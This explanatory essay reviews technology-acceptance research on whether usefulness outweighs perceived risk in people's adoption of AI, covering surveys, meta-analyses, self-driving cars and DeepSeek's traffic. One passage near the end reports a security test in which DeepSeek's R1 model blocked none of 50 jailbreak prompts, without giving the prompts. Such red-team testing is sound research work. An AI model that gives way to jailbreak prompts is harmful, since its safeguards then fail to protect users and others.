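# How user adoption pressures developers to release AI systems before they are trustworthy

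## What do studies of technology acceptance measure?

Researchers in technology acceptance, a field of information systems and psychology, try to explain why people do or don't adopt a new tool. The field developed around office software in the 1980s, and researchers now use its questionnaires to study artificial intelligence (AI), including programs that advise doctors. They most often report that people intend to use a system if they believe it will help them.

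How people decide whether to adopt AI also affects developers, because they compete for users and testing a system for harm takes time. A developer loses little by testing thoroughly if people wait for the results, but if people go by usefulness, a developer that delays a release may lose them to one that does not. The question throughout is therefore whether usefulness leads people to adopt a technology before anyone has shown it to be safe, and how that affects its developers.

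Many studies of technology acceptance measure only acceptance, but are easily mistaken for studies of adoption. Acceptance is a favourable attitude to a system or an intention to use it, and researchers usually measure it by survey. Adoption means starting to use the system and continuing to use it, so researchers have to measure it from behaviour. An accountant may tell a researcher that she plans to use a new program and then never open it. Her colleague may dislike the same program but use it every day because their employer insists.

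### The Technology Acceptance Model

Davis (1985) developed the Technology Acceptance Model in a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One aim was to give designers a way to test whether people would accept a proposed system before anyone installed it. Davis was concerned with software that organisations bought but employees did not use, which probably partly explains why the model leaves out harm from use.

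The technology acceptance model rests on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that a system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how far they believe that using it would take no effort. Together these beliefs shape the person's intention to use the system, and that intention predicts acceptance, according to the summary of the theory in *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023).

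*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) measures each belief with six statements that people rate. The usefulness statements cover working faster, performing better, being more productive, being more effective, finding the job easier and finding the system useful overall. The ease statements cover topics such as learning to operate the system and getting it to do what one wants. Davis tested the statements in two studies with 152 users and four programs. Reliability was high for both sets (.98 for usefulness, .94 for ease), which means that people who agreed with one statement in a set tended to agree with the rest. This is evidence that each set measures a single belief, but not that the belief is correct.

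Davis then calculated the correlation, written *r*, between each belief and use. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in an exact straight line, 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls in an exact straight line as the other rises. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. In the first study, perceived usefulness correlated with current use at .63, so about 40% of the variation in use went along with variation in perceived usefulness. For ease of use, the correlation was .45, or about 20% of the variation. In the second study, the correlations with future use were .85 for usefulness and .59 for ease of use.

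These correlations are large for survey research, but they need some discounting. Users reported their own current use in the first study and predicted their own future use in the second, so the .85 is a correlation between two opinions held by the same person. Current use could also partly explain the .63, since people who already use a program every day have had more chances to find it useful.

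Later studies followed people over time. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, tracked 107 students who were new to a word processor. By the end of 14 weeks, the students' stated intentions correlated with their use at .63. Usefulness then explained more than half of the variation in intentions, while the small effect of ease of use had faded. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* tested the model on an electronic mail system and measured actual usage instead of relying on users' reports of their own behaviour.

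### The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology

By the early 2000s the field had eight prominent models with a total of 32 predictors, many of which were the same idea under different names. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues set out to merge the models in *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (2003). They followed 215 employees in four organisations that were introducing new software: an online meeting tool, a database of product standards, a program for analysing bank accounts and an accounting system. Two organisations let staff choose whether to use the software and two required it. Employees filled in questionnaires after training, one month after the software went live and three months after. The researchers also measured usage from system logs for six months, so the study covers adoption as well as acceptance. The systems logged off idle users after 5 to 15 minutes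 so that long idle periods did not count as use.

The theory that came out of this work, usually shortened to UTAUT, has four predictors. To see how much each one counts for, one needs a second statistic, the path coefficient, written *β*. A correlation looks at two measures and ignores everything else. A path coefficient relates a predictor to an outcome while holding the other predictors constant. In the standardised form that these studies use, *β* is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome shifts when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay where they are. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.)

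A small invented example brings out the difference. A hospital asks its nurses about a new program for scheduling shifts. Perceived risk correlates with intention to use it at −.30, so the nurses who expect more harm plan to use it less. Perceived usefulness correlates with intention at .60. The two beliefs also correlate with each other, at −.50, because a nurse who expects the program to lose shifts tends to think it less useful. With two predictors, the path coefficient for risk is

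*β* (risk) = [*r* (risk, intention) − *r* (usefulness, intention) × *r* (risk, usefulness)] ÷ [1 − *r* (risk, usefulness)²]

= [−.30 − (.60 × −.50)] ÷ [1 − .25] = 0

The same formula with the roles swapped gives usefulness a *β* of .60. Risk had a noticeable correlation with intention, but the correlation disappears once usefulness is held constant. Among nurses who find the program equally useful, those who worry about it plan to use it just as much as those who don't.

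A *β* of zero could mean that risk makes no difference to these nurses. It could also mean that fear of lost shifts lowers their opinion of the program's usefulness, which in turn lowers their intention to use it. In that case, making the program seem safer would raise their intention. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to change the nurses' sense of the risk and see what they did.

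Here are the four predictors, each with a sample statement and the path coefficients that Venkatesh and colleagues found when the model included all four.

| Predictor | The user's belief | Sample statement | *β* on intention, after training | *β* on intention, three months after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The system will help me do my job better | "I would find the system useful in my job" | .46 | .59 |
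| Effort expectancy | The system is easy to use | "I would find the system easy to use" | .20 | .09 |
| Social influence | People who count for me think I should use it | "People who influence my behavior think that I should use the system" | .13 | .07 |
| Facilitating conditions | The organisation and its equipment support use | "I have the resources necessary to use the system" | .03 | .01 |

Performance expectancy combines perceived usefulness with four near-synonyms from the other models. It is the only one of the four factors that had a statistically reliable effect on intention at every point, and its coefficient grew as people got to know the software. Effort expectancy had a reliable effect only right after training. Social influence mattered mostly early on and where the employer required use. Facilitating conditions had little effect on intention but helped explain logged use later,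 especially among older workers.

The often-cited finding that the theory explains 70% of the variation in people's intentions depends on a version in which the effects differ by gender, age, experience and whether use is voluntary, fitted to all three rounds of questionnaires at once. In any single round, the direct effects alone explained about 40%. Intention predicted logged use with a *β* of about .60, and the direct effects explained between 36% and 39% of the variation in use. Multiplying the coefficients along this path (.46 × .61) implies that an employee one standard deviation above average in performance expectancy after training would, through intention, be about .28 of a standard deviation above average in use over the following weeks. Usefulness does predict adoption, but much less strongly than the .85 in Davis's second study might suggest.

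### Where safety would go

Neither core model has a term for safety. The closest measure in the 2003 study was anxiety. Venkatesh and colleagues asked employees whether the software intimidated them, whether they feared making mistakes they could not correct, and whether they were scared of losing data by pressing the wrong key. After training, anxiety correlated with intention at −.23. It had no reliable effect once the other predictors were in the model, and the researchers left it out of the theory because they judged that perceived ease of use already captured it. The invented nurses followed the same pattern. The study could have missed a small effect, since the researchers calculated that it had less than a 50% chance of detecting one, compared with more than 95% for a medium-sized effect.

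This omission was reasonable for a meeting tool or an accounting package but looks less so for a system that recommends a diagnosis, and later researchers have added what was missing. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Kleine, 2024) pooled 17 studies of programs that give clinicians advice on individual cases. Enough of those studies measured trust and perceived risk for the meta-analysis to include both. Trust correlated with intention to use the programs at .73, perceived risk at only −.21. In *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI*, Wolfe, Price and colleagues (2025) put attitude, confidence in one's own ability and anxiety back into the model for a survey of 2,257 employees of a consulting firm. They argue that AI provokes fears about job loss, loss of control and algorithmic errors, and that these fears operate independently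 of how useful people find it.

In one of the new trust statements, which Kleine gives as an example, clinicians rate whether they believe AI could provide a "completely accurate" diagnosis service. In one perceived-risk statement, they rate whether the system might malfunction and mislead them. Both record clinicians' opinions of the system's accuracy, so a program that misses one tumour in three could score well on each. The trust statement also comes close to measuring usefulness, since a clinician who believes the advice is accurate will presumably expect it to help. This makes it hard to tell how much of the .73 is due to trust alone.

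Adding another survey question to the 2003 study would not have shown whether actual safety affects adoption. Everybody within an organisation answered about the same software, so its true failure rate was the same for all of them and could not correlate with differences in their answers. A larger survey of opinions about a single product would have the same problem. To learn whether safer systems win more users, researchers have to compare systems that differ in safety, or watch what the users of one system do when evidence of harm comes out.

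Researchers in this field had often assumed that getting people to use a system would bring good results. Venkatesh and colleagues wrote that this assumption "remains to be tested", and they called for studies of whether systems that people like and use heavily also benefit their organisations.

### Perceived risk, demonstrated safety, trust and trustworthiness

Much confusion about adoption and safety comes from treating these four things as one. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A company releases a chatbot that answers medical questions. Nine in ten users give it a thumbs-up, and most of them come back. Some months later, a group of doctors asks it 200 typical questions and finds that 60 of the answers are wrong in ways that could hurt someone.

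Perceived risk is the extent to which users expect harm or loss. Here it is low, with most users rating the danger 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. They would have given the same ratings whether the doctors had found two bad answers or a hundred, because they have not seen the doctors' results and few of them can spot a wrong answer about a drug dose.

Trust is a willingness to depend on the chatbot when it might fail. A man with chest pain trusts the chatbot if he stays home because it attributed the pain to a pulled muscle. People trust a system more easily when they think the risk is low, but they can also trust one they think is risky. Someone who cannot afford a doctor may know that the chatbot makes serious mistakes and depend on it anyway.

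Trustworthiness belongs to the chatbot. It consists of the properties that would justify depending on it, such as giving correct answers and flagging the questions that it cannot answer safely. With 30% of its answers dangerously wrong, this chatbot has little of it, and it had just as little on the day before the doctors began. (How closely people's reliance follows a system's reliability is called trust calibration, and here it is poor.)

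Demonstrated safety requires evidence that does not depend on users' opinions, such as tests or incident records. Before the doctors' test, there was no such evidence that this chatbot was safe or unsafe. Afterwards, there was good evidence that it was unsafe. A rival chatbot might be trustworthy and still have no demonstrated safety because nobody has checked it.

Now suppose the company spends three months cutting the 60 dangerous answers to 10. The chatbot is far more trustworthy, and a second round of testing would show it. But most users never noticed the old errors, so they have no reason to change their ratings. The thumbs-up rate stays at about nine in ten, and a manager who watches only that number sees no improvement from the three months of work.

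## Does usefulness predict AI adoption better than perceived risk does?

In surveys about AI, including several large ones, people who expect a system to help them are much more likely to accept it, while their worries about it make a smaller difference. But trust often predicts acceptance at least as well as usefulness does, and the pattern holds only partly for self-driving cars. Hardly any of the studies compared systems that differed in actual safety, so they give better evidence about which beliefs accompany a willingness to use AI than about whether people would wait for proof of safety.

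### Benefits, risks and trust in 47 countries

One of the largest surveys, the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It used online panels that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and region. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study and contributed expertise, although the university team states that it did the research independently. One of the main findings, that people trust AI more when they believe in the safeguards around it, suits KPMG's business because the firm also sells advice on managing AI. That is a reason for other researchers to repeat the study, though it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

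About 66% of respondents said they regularly used AI tools on purpose, but only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output or sharing information with them. "Regularly" meant at least every few months, and only 38% used AI every week. Even so, many people must use AI without trusting it. Of the respondents who answered about generative AI (programs such as chatbots that produce text or images), 44% were willing to trust it and 56% were unwilling or undecided. If this group used AI at the same rate as respondents overall, at least 22% of them must have used it without clearly trusting it, because 66% and 56% add up to 122%.

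Gillespie and colleagues then estimated how several beliefs relate to trust and to acceptance, which here means approving of the use of AI. They used a structural equation model, a method that estimates a whole set of path coefficients together. In the model, a belief can affect acceptance directly, and it can also affect trust, which in turn affects acceptance with a coefficient of .43. The total effect is therefore

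total = direct path to acceptance + (path to trust × .43)

For expected benefits, this gives .22 + (.23 × .43) = .32. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other beliefs.

| Belief | Path to trust | Direct path to acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional confidence | .62 | .17 | .44 |
| Expected benefits | .23 | .22 | .32 |
| AI knowledge, skill and training | .11 | .12 | .17 |
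| Perceived risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 |

Expected benefits thus count for almost four times as much as perceived risks, and institutional confidence counts for more than either. Respondents scored high on institutional confidence if they thought that current laws and safeguards make AI safe, and that governments, companies and universities would use AI in the public interest. This is largely a belief about safety, so people seem to care whether somebody is looking after safety, despite the weak result for perceived risk. But few of them would know whether anybody is, since 83% were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. This confidence could rise or fall without any change in the AI systems.

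The model also predicts approval, so it is only an indirect guide to adoption. Many of the risks on the questionnaire were to society, such as job losses and misinformation. Someone who fears mass unemployment won't save any jobs by giving up a chatbot, so this fear could lower their approval without changing their own use. Fear of personal harm might discourage use more. Gillespie and colleagues give simple correlations with reported use, which are slightly higher for trust (.48) and belief in adequate regulation (.45) than for benefits (about .40).

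Comparisons between countries fit the idea that benefits drive use. In emerging economies, 80% of people used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more likely to expect benefits (90% compared with 79%), but about equally likely to be concerned about the risks (78% compared with 79%). Concern cannot explain the gap in use. Expected benefits might, but so might confidence in regulation, since 55% of people in emerging economies thought the safeguards were adequate, compared with 37% in advanced economies.

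Use also grew while people became more worried. The Melbourne team had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. By the second survey, the share of employees who used AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, and the share who said their organisation used it had risen from 34% to 71%. Over the same period, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%, and the share willing to rely on it fell from 52% to 43%. This is probably the study's best evidence that worry does not prevent adoption, because it concerns reported use and not just approval. But much better free tools had become available in the meantime, and use might have grown faster if people had been less worried.

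### Medical AI

Meta-analyses show a similar pattern in medicine. *The Risk Paradox and Trust-Mediated Adoption of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 samples totalling 32,829 healthcare students and professionals. Performance expectancy predicted the intention to use medical AI (*β* = .312), while the effect of perceived risk was not statistically significant (*β* = −.075). The results did not differ reliably between students and practising professionals.

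The non-significant result for perceived risk does not show that risk has no effect. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from −.260 to .115, which includes both zero and a modest deterrent effect. The interval for performance expectancy runs from .185 to .425. The data therefore favour usefulness, although the two effects could be similar in size at the extremes of their intervals.

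The earlier meta-analysis of clinicians by Kleine allows a comparison before any other beliefs enter the model. Across its 18 samples, with 3,871 people in total, perceived usefulness correlated with intention at .66, somewhat less strongly than trust (.73) but far more strongly than perceived risk (−.21). Squaring these figures shows that about 44% of the variation in intention goes along with usefulness, 53% with trust and 4% with risk. (The three shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%.)

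Kleine also estimated how much the true correlations vary between settings. The middle 80% should fall between .50 and .82 for usefulness and between −.45 and .02 for risk, so even a strong result for risk is about as large as a weak one for usefulness. The range for risk is still wide, which may be partly due to differences in users' jobs. In one study Kleine describes, perceived risk predicted intention among doctors in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, but not among radiologists and pathologists. Perhaps surgeons worry more because they have to act on the advice themselves.

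The two meta-analyses cover much the same subject and may share some studies, so together they provide weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would.

### Trust as a rival to usefulness

Usefulness looks like a weaker predictor of adoption once researchers also measure trust. When Kleine put trust, perceived risk and the four standard predictors into one model, trust had the largest coefficient (.42). Facilitating conditions, such as training and technical support, came next at .32. The coefficient for performance expectancy, which measures expected usefulness, was .18, and the coefficient for perceived risk was −.05. Of the variation the model explained, Kleine attributed 33% to trust, 19% to performance expectancy and 2% to risk.

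The results are closer in studies of ChatGPT. *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 studies with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. Credibility, meaning how accurate and trustworthy people think the output is, correlated with the intention to use ChatGPT at .600, and usefulness at .558. The meta-analysis has no figure for perceived risk. Santini and colleagues note that too few of the studies had measured AI anxiety or ethical concerns for them to pool the results, so they could not compare these with usefulness.

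Usefulness may increase adoption partly by increasing trust. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) pooled 40 studies in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* and found that usefulness influenced acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. Pham and colleagues likewise found that part of the effect of performance expectancy (.100) ran through trust. On this account, people trust a system because they expect it to work well, and that trust makes them willing to use it. If so, a large coefficient for trust partly reflects the effect of usefulness.

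The balance also differs between groups of users. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who already used chatbots for emotional support. Overall, perceived benefits (*β* = .476) and trust (*β* = .348) both predicted how often people said they used a chatbot for this purpose. The researchers then estimated both relationships separately for different groups. The coefficients below are in the units of the questionnaire scales, so they can exceed 1.

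| Group | Trust to use | Perceived benefits to use |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | .416 | .738 |
| Aged 35–44 | .708 | .351 |
| Aged 45 and over | .165 (not significant) | 1.179 |
| No college degree | .077 (not significant) | 1.219 |
| Undergraduate degree | .556 | .531 |
| Postgraduate or professional degree | .511 | .698 |

Trust was also not a significant predictor for people who rated their own social status as low. That group had only 190 members, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and the overall test for differences by status was only marginal. The results for age and education are firmer. Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that educated and better-off users need to trust a chatbot before they use it, while older and poorer users are swayed by practical advantages, such as its being available at any hour. If that is right, the people with the fewest alternatives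 may also be the least likely to wait until they trust the system.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars should be a hard test of whether usefulness predicts adoption, because a passenger who misjudges the car's safety may die. Trust and safety do matter more here. *What drives people to use automated vehicles?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) pooled 36 studies and found that trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by perceived usefulness and then perceived risk. Trust came first in every subgroup. Perceived risk remained significant only in American samples, among middle-aged people and for fully automated vehicles. The last makes sense because a fully automated car has no driver to step in when it makes a mistake.

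*Early bird catches the worm! Meta-analysis of autonomous vehicles adoption* (Gopinath and Narayanamurthy, 2022) drew on 65 studies with 37,076 participants and listed safety, usefulness and trust among the critical predictors of intention to adopt. *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 107 studies, found that usefulness and trust remained significant but that fear of losing autonomy and personal control also influenced adoption. Control may come up so often in this research because a passenger on a motorway can't undo a car's mistake as easily as an office worker can delete a chatbot's draft.

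Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues point out in *The central role of trust and perceived risk* that greater safety is one of the most important benefits of self-driving cars, yet perceived risk is a key barrier to their adoption. Somebody who expects these cars to prevent crashes may therefore report high usefulness and low risk for the same reason, which further complicates comparing the two.

Other studies of self-driving cars seem to favour usefulness, but their designs were unlikely to detect an effect of risk. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves under certain conditions but need a driver who can take over. Usefulness, the approval of other people and expected enjoyment were the main predictors of intention. The model did not include perceived risk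 or trust, so it cannot show how usefulness compares with either. Respondents also answered after reading a description of the cars, not after riding in one.

Evidence closer to real experience comes from the Chinese city of Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu runs a large driverless taxi service. For *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2025) obtained 336 usable questionnaires from people in the city, about 60% of whom had ridden in one of the taxis. Fares were roughly a third of those for ordinary taxis, and sensitivity to cost was among the strongest predictors of choosing a driverless one. But respondents made hypothetical choices, ranking four ways of making each of ten journeys. The sample journey in the paper lists travel times, price, number of transfers and punctuality, with no crash rates or other safety figures. The study is good evidence that price matters to these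 travellers, but it could not show whether they would accept more danger for a lower fare.

### Why perceived risk may look weak

People's judgments of a technology's risks and benefits are linked. In *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) had people rate both for a range of activities and technologies. The more benefit people saw in something, the less risk they tended to see in it, and this link was related to how favourably they viewed it overall. Actual risks and benefits need not follow this pattern. If anything, one would expect actual risk and benefit to rise together among technologies in common use, because people have little reason to keep one that is both dangerous and useless.

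Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, used two experiments to test an explanation for the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In the first, people rated risks and benefits under time pressure, which leaves less room for careful thought, and the link grew stronger. In the second, people read that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks, and they tended to change their judgement of whichever quality the information left out. After reading that the benefits were high, they also judged the risk to be lower, and after reading that the risk was low, they also judged the benefits to be higher. The researchers concluded that people derive both judgements from a general good or bad feeling about the technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

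This suggests that AI developers can make a product seem safer just by making it more useful. Surveys about self-driving vehicles are at least consistent with people having a general attitude toward a product. *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles* notes that several of the best predictors of acceptance correlate with one another, and treats this as support for a single underlying attitude.

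The affect heuristic also causes trouble for any statistical model that includes both beliefs. As with the invented nurses, the path coefficient for risk leaves out any effect that fear has by making a system seem less useful. Kleine's correlations can be used to work out how closely the two beliefs would have to go together for that coefficient to vanish. In a model with only these two predictors, the coefficient for risk is zero when

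*r* (risk, usefulness) = *r* (risk, intention) ÷ *r* (usefulness, intention) = −.21 ÷ .66 = −.32

A moderate inverse link would therefore be enough. A stronger one would make the risk coefficient positive, which would wrongly suggest that clinicians are more willing to use a system because they consider it risky. Something similar happened to ease of use in Kleine's meta-analysis. It correlated with intention at .55 on its own, but its coefficient was −.06 in the model with trust and perceived risk. That negative coefficient doesn't mean clinicians prefer software that is hard to use.

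The study of emotional support gives a rough idea of how much of a worry's effect on use can come from lowering perceived benefits. Amat-Lefort and colleagues measured perceived bias, which includes the belief that a chatbot makes prejudiced assumptions about the user, and assumed that it could affect use only through perceived benefits or trust. The effect through benefits was −.297 × .476 = −.14, and the effect through trust was −.111 × .348 = −.04. Nearly four fifths of the total effect of −.18 therefore ran through benefits, and a model that held benefits constant would have missed that part.

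The effect on adoption depends on which belief changes first. If fear makes a system seem less useful, perceived risk deters people more than its coefficient suggests. If usefulness makes a system seem less risky, the small coefficient may be about right, and developers can reduce fear by adding features. If a general feeling drives both beliefs, neither coefficient shows how changing one belief alone would affect adoption. In the experiments by Finucane and colleagues, changing either judgement tended to change the other, so the results don't justify choosing only one of these accounts.

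The inverse link cannot explain everything, though, because Kleine's correlation of −.21 is weak even with no other belief in the model to absorb its effect. The questions may be part of the reason. A careful doctor who uses the system every day and one who refuses to use it could be equally ready to agree that it might malfunction. Asking how often they expect it to harm a patient might distinguish them better.

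### What the surveys leave untested

Most of these results come from questionnaires that people filled in once, so they don't establish what caused what. Practice with a tool may have made it seem useful, as with the users in Davis's first study, and could also have made it seem less risky if nothing had gone wrong. Amat-Lefort and colleagues also questioned only active users, so their data left out anyone who had avoided chatbots out of fear or had tried one and given up. Perceived risk could keep many people from starting to use chatbots and still show little connection with how often existing users return.

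Most of the research also measures acceptance but not actual use. Only three of Kleine's 18 samples, totaling 478 people, included actual use. Intention and use correlated very strongly in those three (.85 after correction for measurement error), but three samples are a small basis for conclusions about a whole profession. *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, a review of 35 articles, found that most of the studies assessed acceptance through self-reports.

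The results also vary a great deal between studies. A statistic called *I*² measures the share of this variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. It was between 97% and 99% for the correlations that Pham and colleagues pooled, and above 90% for most of those in the ChatGPT meta-analysis. Kleine's wide range for perceived risk suggests that some of these differences are large, though a high *I*² alone does not prove it, because in big samples even small differences stand out from chance. An average across surgeons in one country and radiology students in another may not describe either group well.

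The amount of resistance to AI that researchers find also seems to depend on how they set up a study. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) examined research on this resistance and found smaller effects in studies with more realistic conditions. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found only a small reluctance to accept AI, which was shrinking over time. Both findings suggest that hypothetical questions may exaggerate people's reluctance. If so, worry could matter even less in practice than in surveys.

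The most serious problem for this question is that the studies did not vary how safe the systems had been shown to be. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned survey respondents to answer about AI in general, generative AI, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in healthcare. People were most willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%, compared with 42% for hiring and promotion), even though medical mistakes can kill. But the descriptions differed in what the systems were for, and none included a failure rate. In most of this research, usefulness predicts intentions to use AI better than perceived risk does, but this does not establish that people would adopt a useful system after tests had shown it to be dangerous.

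When researchers ask people directly about proof of safety, the answers suggest the opposite. In the Melbourne survey, four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as reliability monitoring, human oversight or independent checks. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2020) in which people wanted self-driving cars to be substantially safer than human drivers before they would find them acceptable. But respondents could demand high standards without giving up a useful chatbot, or a taxi ride at a third of the usual fare, while they waited for the evidence.

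## Do people stop using an AI system when it is shown to be unsafe?

This question has to be answered from people's behavior, because those who demand proof of safety in a survey may still use a chatbot an hour later. People use an AI system less after seeing it make mistakes. There is little evidence that they stop using it because someone else has found a fault they hadn't noticed, although the usage figures on this are harder to interpret than they appear.

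### Worried users

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half (49%) used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 71% thought the growing use of AI would make their personal information less secure. As in the Melbourne survey, these groups must overlap. At least 20% of adults (about two in five users) both used a chatbot and expected this harm.

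Two surveys from December 2025 allow the same calculation. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports one, and *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (Verian, 2026) reports the other, from a random-sample panel of British adults.

| Survey | Share with a concern | Share who use AI | Minimum share with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, US | 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure | 49% (chatbots) | 20% |
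| Navigator Research, US | 70% are concerned about increased AI use | 77% | 47% |
| Verian, UK | 75% are concerned about irresponsible use of AI | 69% | 44% |

The real overlaps are probably larger, since the minimums assume that every non-user is concerned. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October 2026, reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

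Concern about AI and use of it have also risen together in the United States, as they did in the Melbourne survey. The share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though Pew changed its question between those years. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew figures on the website of the survey company SSRS.

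Concern does keep some people from using chatbots. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users for their reasons, and 54% named worries about their personal information as a major one, while 45% named distrust of the answers. That 54% is about 28% of all US adults. The 28% probably overstates how many people would start using chatbots if the privacy problem went away. Lack of interest was the most common major reason (60%), and respondents could name several reasons, so people who didn't want a chatbot anyway could also cite privacy.

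### Using AI without relying on it

People who use AI without trusting it may still care about safety. They may use it only for tasks where a mistake would do little harm, such as finding a recipe, and not ask it about a rash. In the Pew survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 10% for emotional support. YouGov found in December 2025 that 34% of UK adults used AI frequently, but 72% would not trust it to act on their behalf without approval.

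King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed deliberately limited how much AI they used. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working as before (22%).

The figures for different tasks are weaker evidence of caution than they seem. Most people look something up every day but need medical advice only now and then, so fewer would ask a chatbot for medical advice even if they trusted it completely. One in five adults is also a lot of people to be using chatbots this way when a wrong answer can injure someone. In focus groups run by Navigator Research, several people used AI to save on healthcare costs, and an uninsured woman from North Carolina said she uses it to decide whether to see a doctor.

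People may also use AI without freely choosing to. In the same survey by King's College London, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI. In another of the university's surveys, from April 2026, 48% of people said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, yet more people expected to use AI in future (43%) than did not (26%). An employee whose company builds AI into its email program uses it without having judged it safe.

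### Denmark and Romania

A country can have far more AI users than another without having more trust in AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compared the European Union countries with the highest and lowest use of generative AI. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes aged 16 to 74 had used it in the past three months, compared with 17.8% of Romanians. But Romanians trusted AI at least as much, scoring 4.1 on a seven-point scale to the Danes' 3.8.

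The gap in use was widest at work. Romanians used generative AI privately at 43% of the Danish rate, but for work at only 19%. This suggests that many Romanians are held back by a lack of occasion or skills to use AI rather than by distrust. In a separate survey, 89% of Danes but only 56% of Romanians considered themselves skilled enough to use recent digital technology in daily life. Lucau and colleagues prefer this explanation but acknowledge that their data cannot separate it from others.

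The comparison is weakened by combining two surveys with different samples and different definitions of use. The figures for use come from the EU's statistical office, but the trust scores come from the Melbourne study, whose online panels in emerging economies contained too many young, urban and university-educated people. The Melbourne study also measured use, and it found regular use of any kind of AI slightly more common in Romania (62%) than in Denmark (57%). Within that study, then, the country with more trust also had more regular use, and the mismatch appears only when the two surveys are combined.

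Danish figures avoid this problem because they track change over time. Between October 2023 and December 2025, private use of generative AI in Denmark rose from 33% to 62%, while an index of trust in AI from the same research centre stayed at 0.41. A general rise in trust therefore does not explain the growth in use.

### DeepSeek and OpenClaw

Surveys like these don't show how people respond to bad news about a particular product. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is one example. In January 2025 it launched a free chatbot app, and media reports that the app matched the best American systems at a fraction of the computing cost made it famous within weeks. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimates that DeepSeek's website averaged about 300,000 visits a day in December 2024. TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long* gives the firm's figures for late January.

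| Date in 2025 | Visits to DeepSeek's website |
|---|---|
| 25 January | 8.2 million |
| 28 January | 49.0 million |
| 29 January | 40.8 million |
| 30 January | 34.1 million |
| 31 January | 29.2 million |

On 31 January, researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a security test of DeepSeek's R1 model. The model blocked none of their 50 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Visits to DeepSeek were lower in February than at their peak, but they had started to fall two days before the test came out and were already down by 30% the day before, so something else must have started the decline. Many people had probably visited once out of curiosity.

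DeepSeek's app stayed popular after the warnings. On 6 February, Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, reported that DeepSeek's apps had been among the three most downloaded free apps since their debut. By then experts had also found that the apps sent some user and device data to Chinese companies without encryption. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) describes monthly figures showing that Chinese sites' share of visits to prominent chatbot sites rose from 2–3% in 2024 to as much as 13% in February 2025. But February was the first full month after DeepSeek became famous, so traffic would have risen anyway, and it might have risen more without the warnings.

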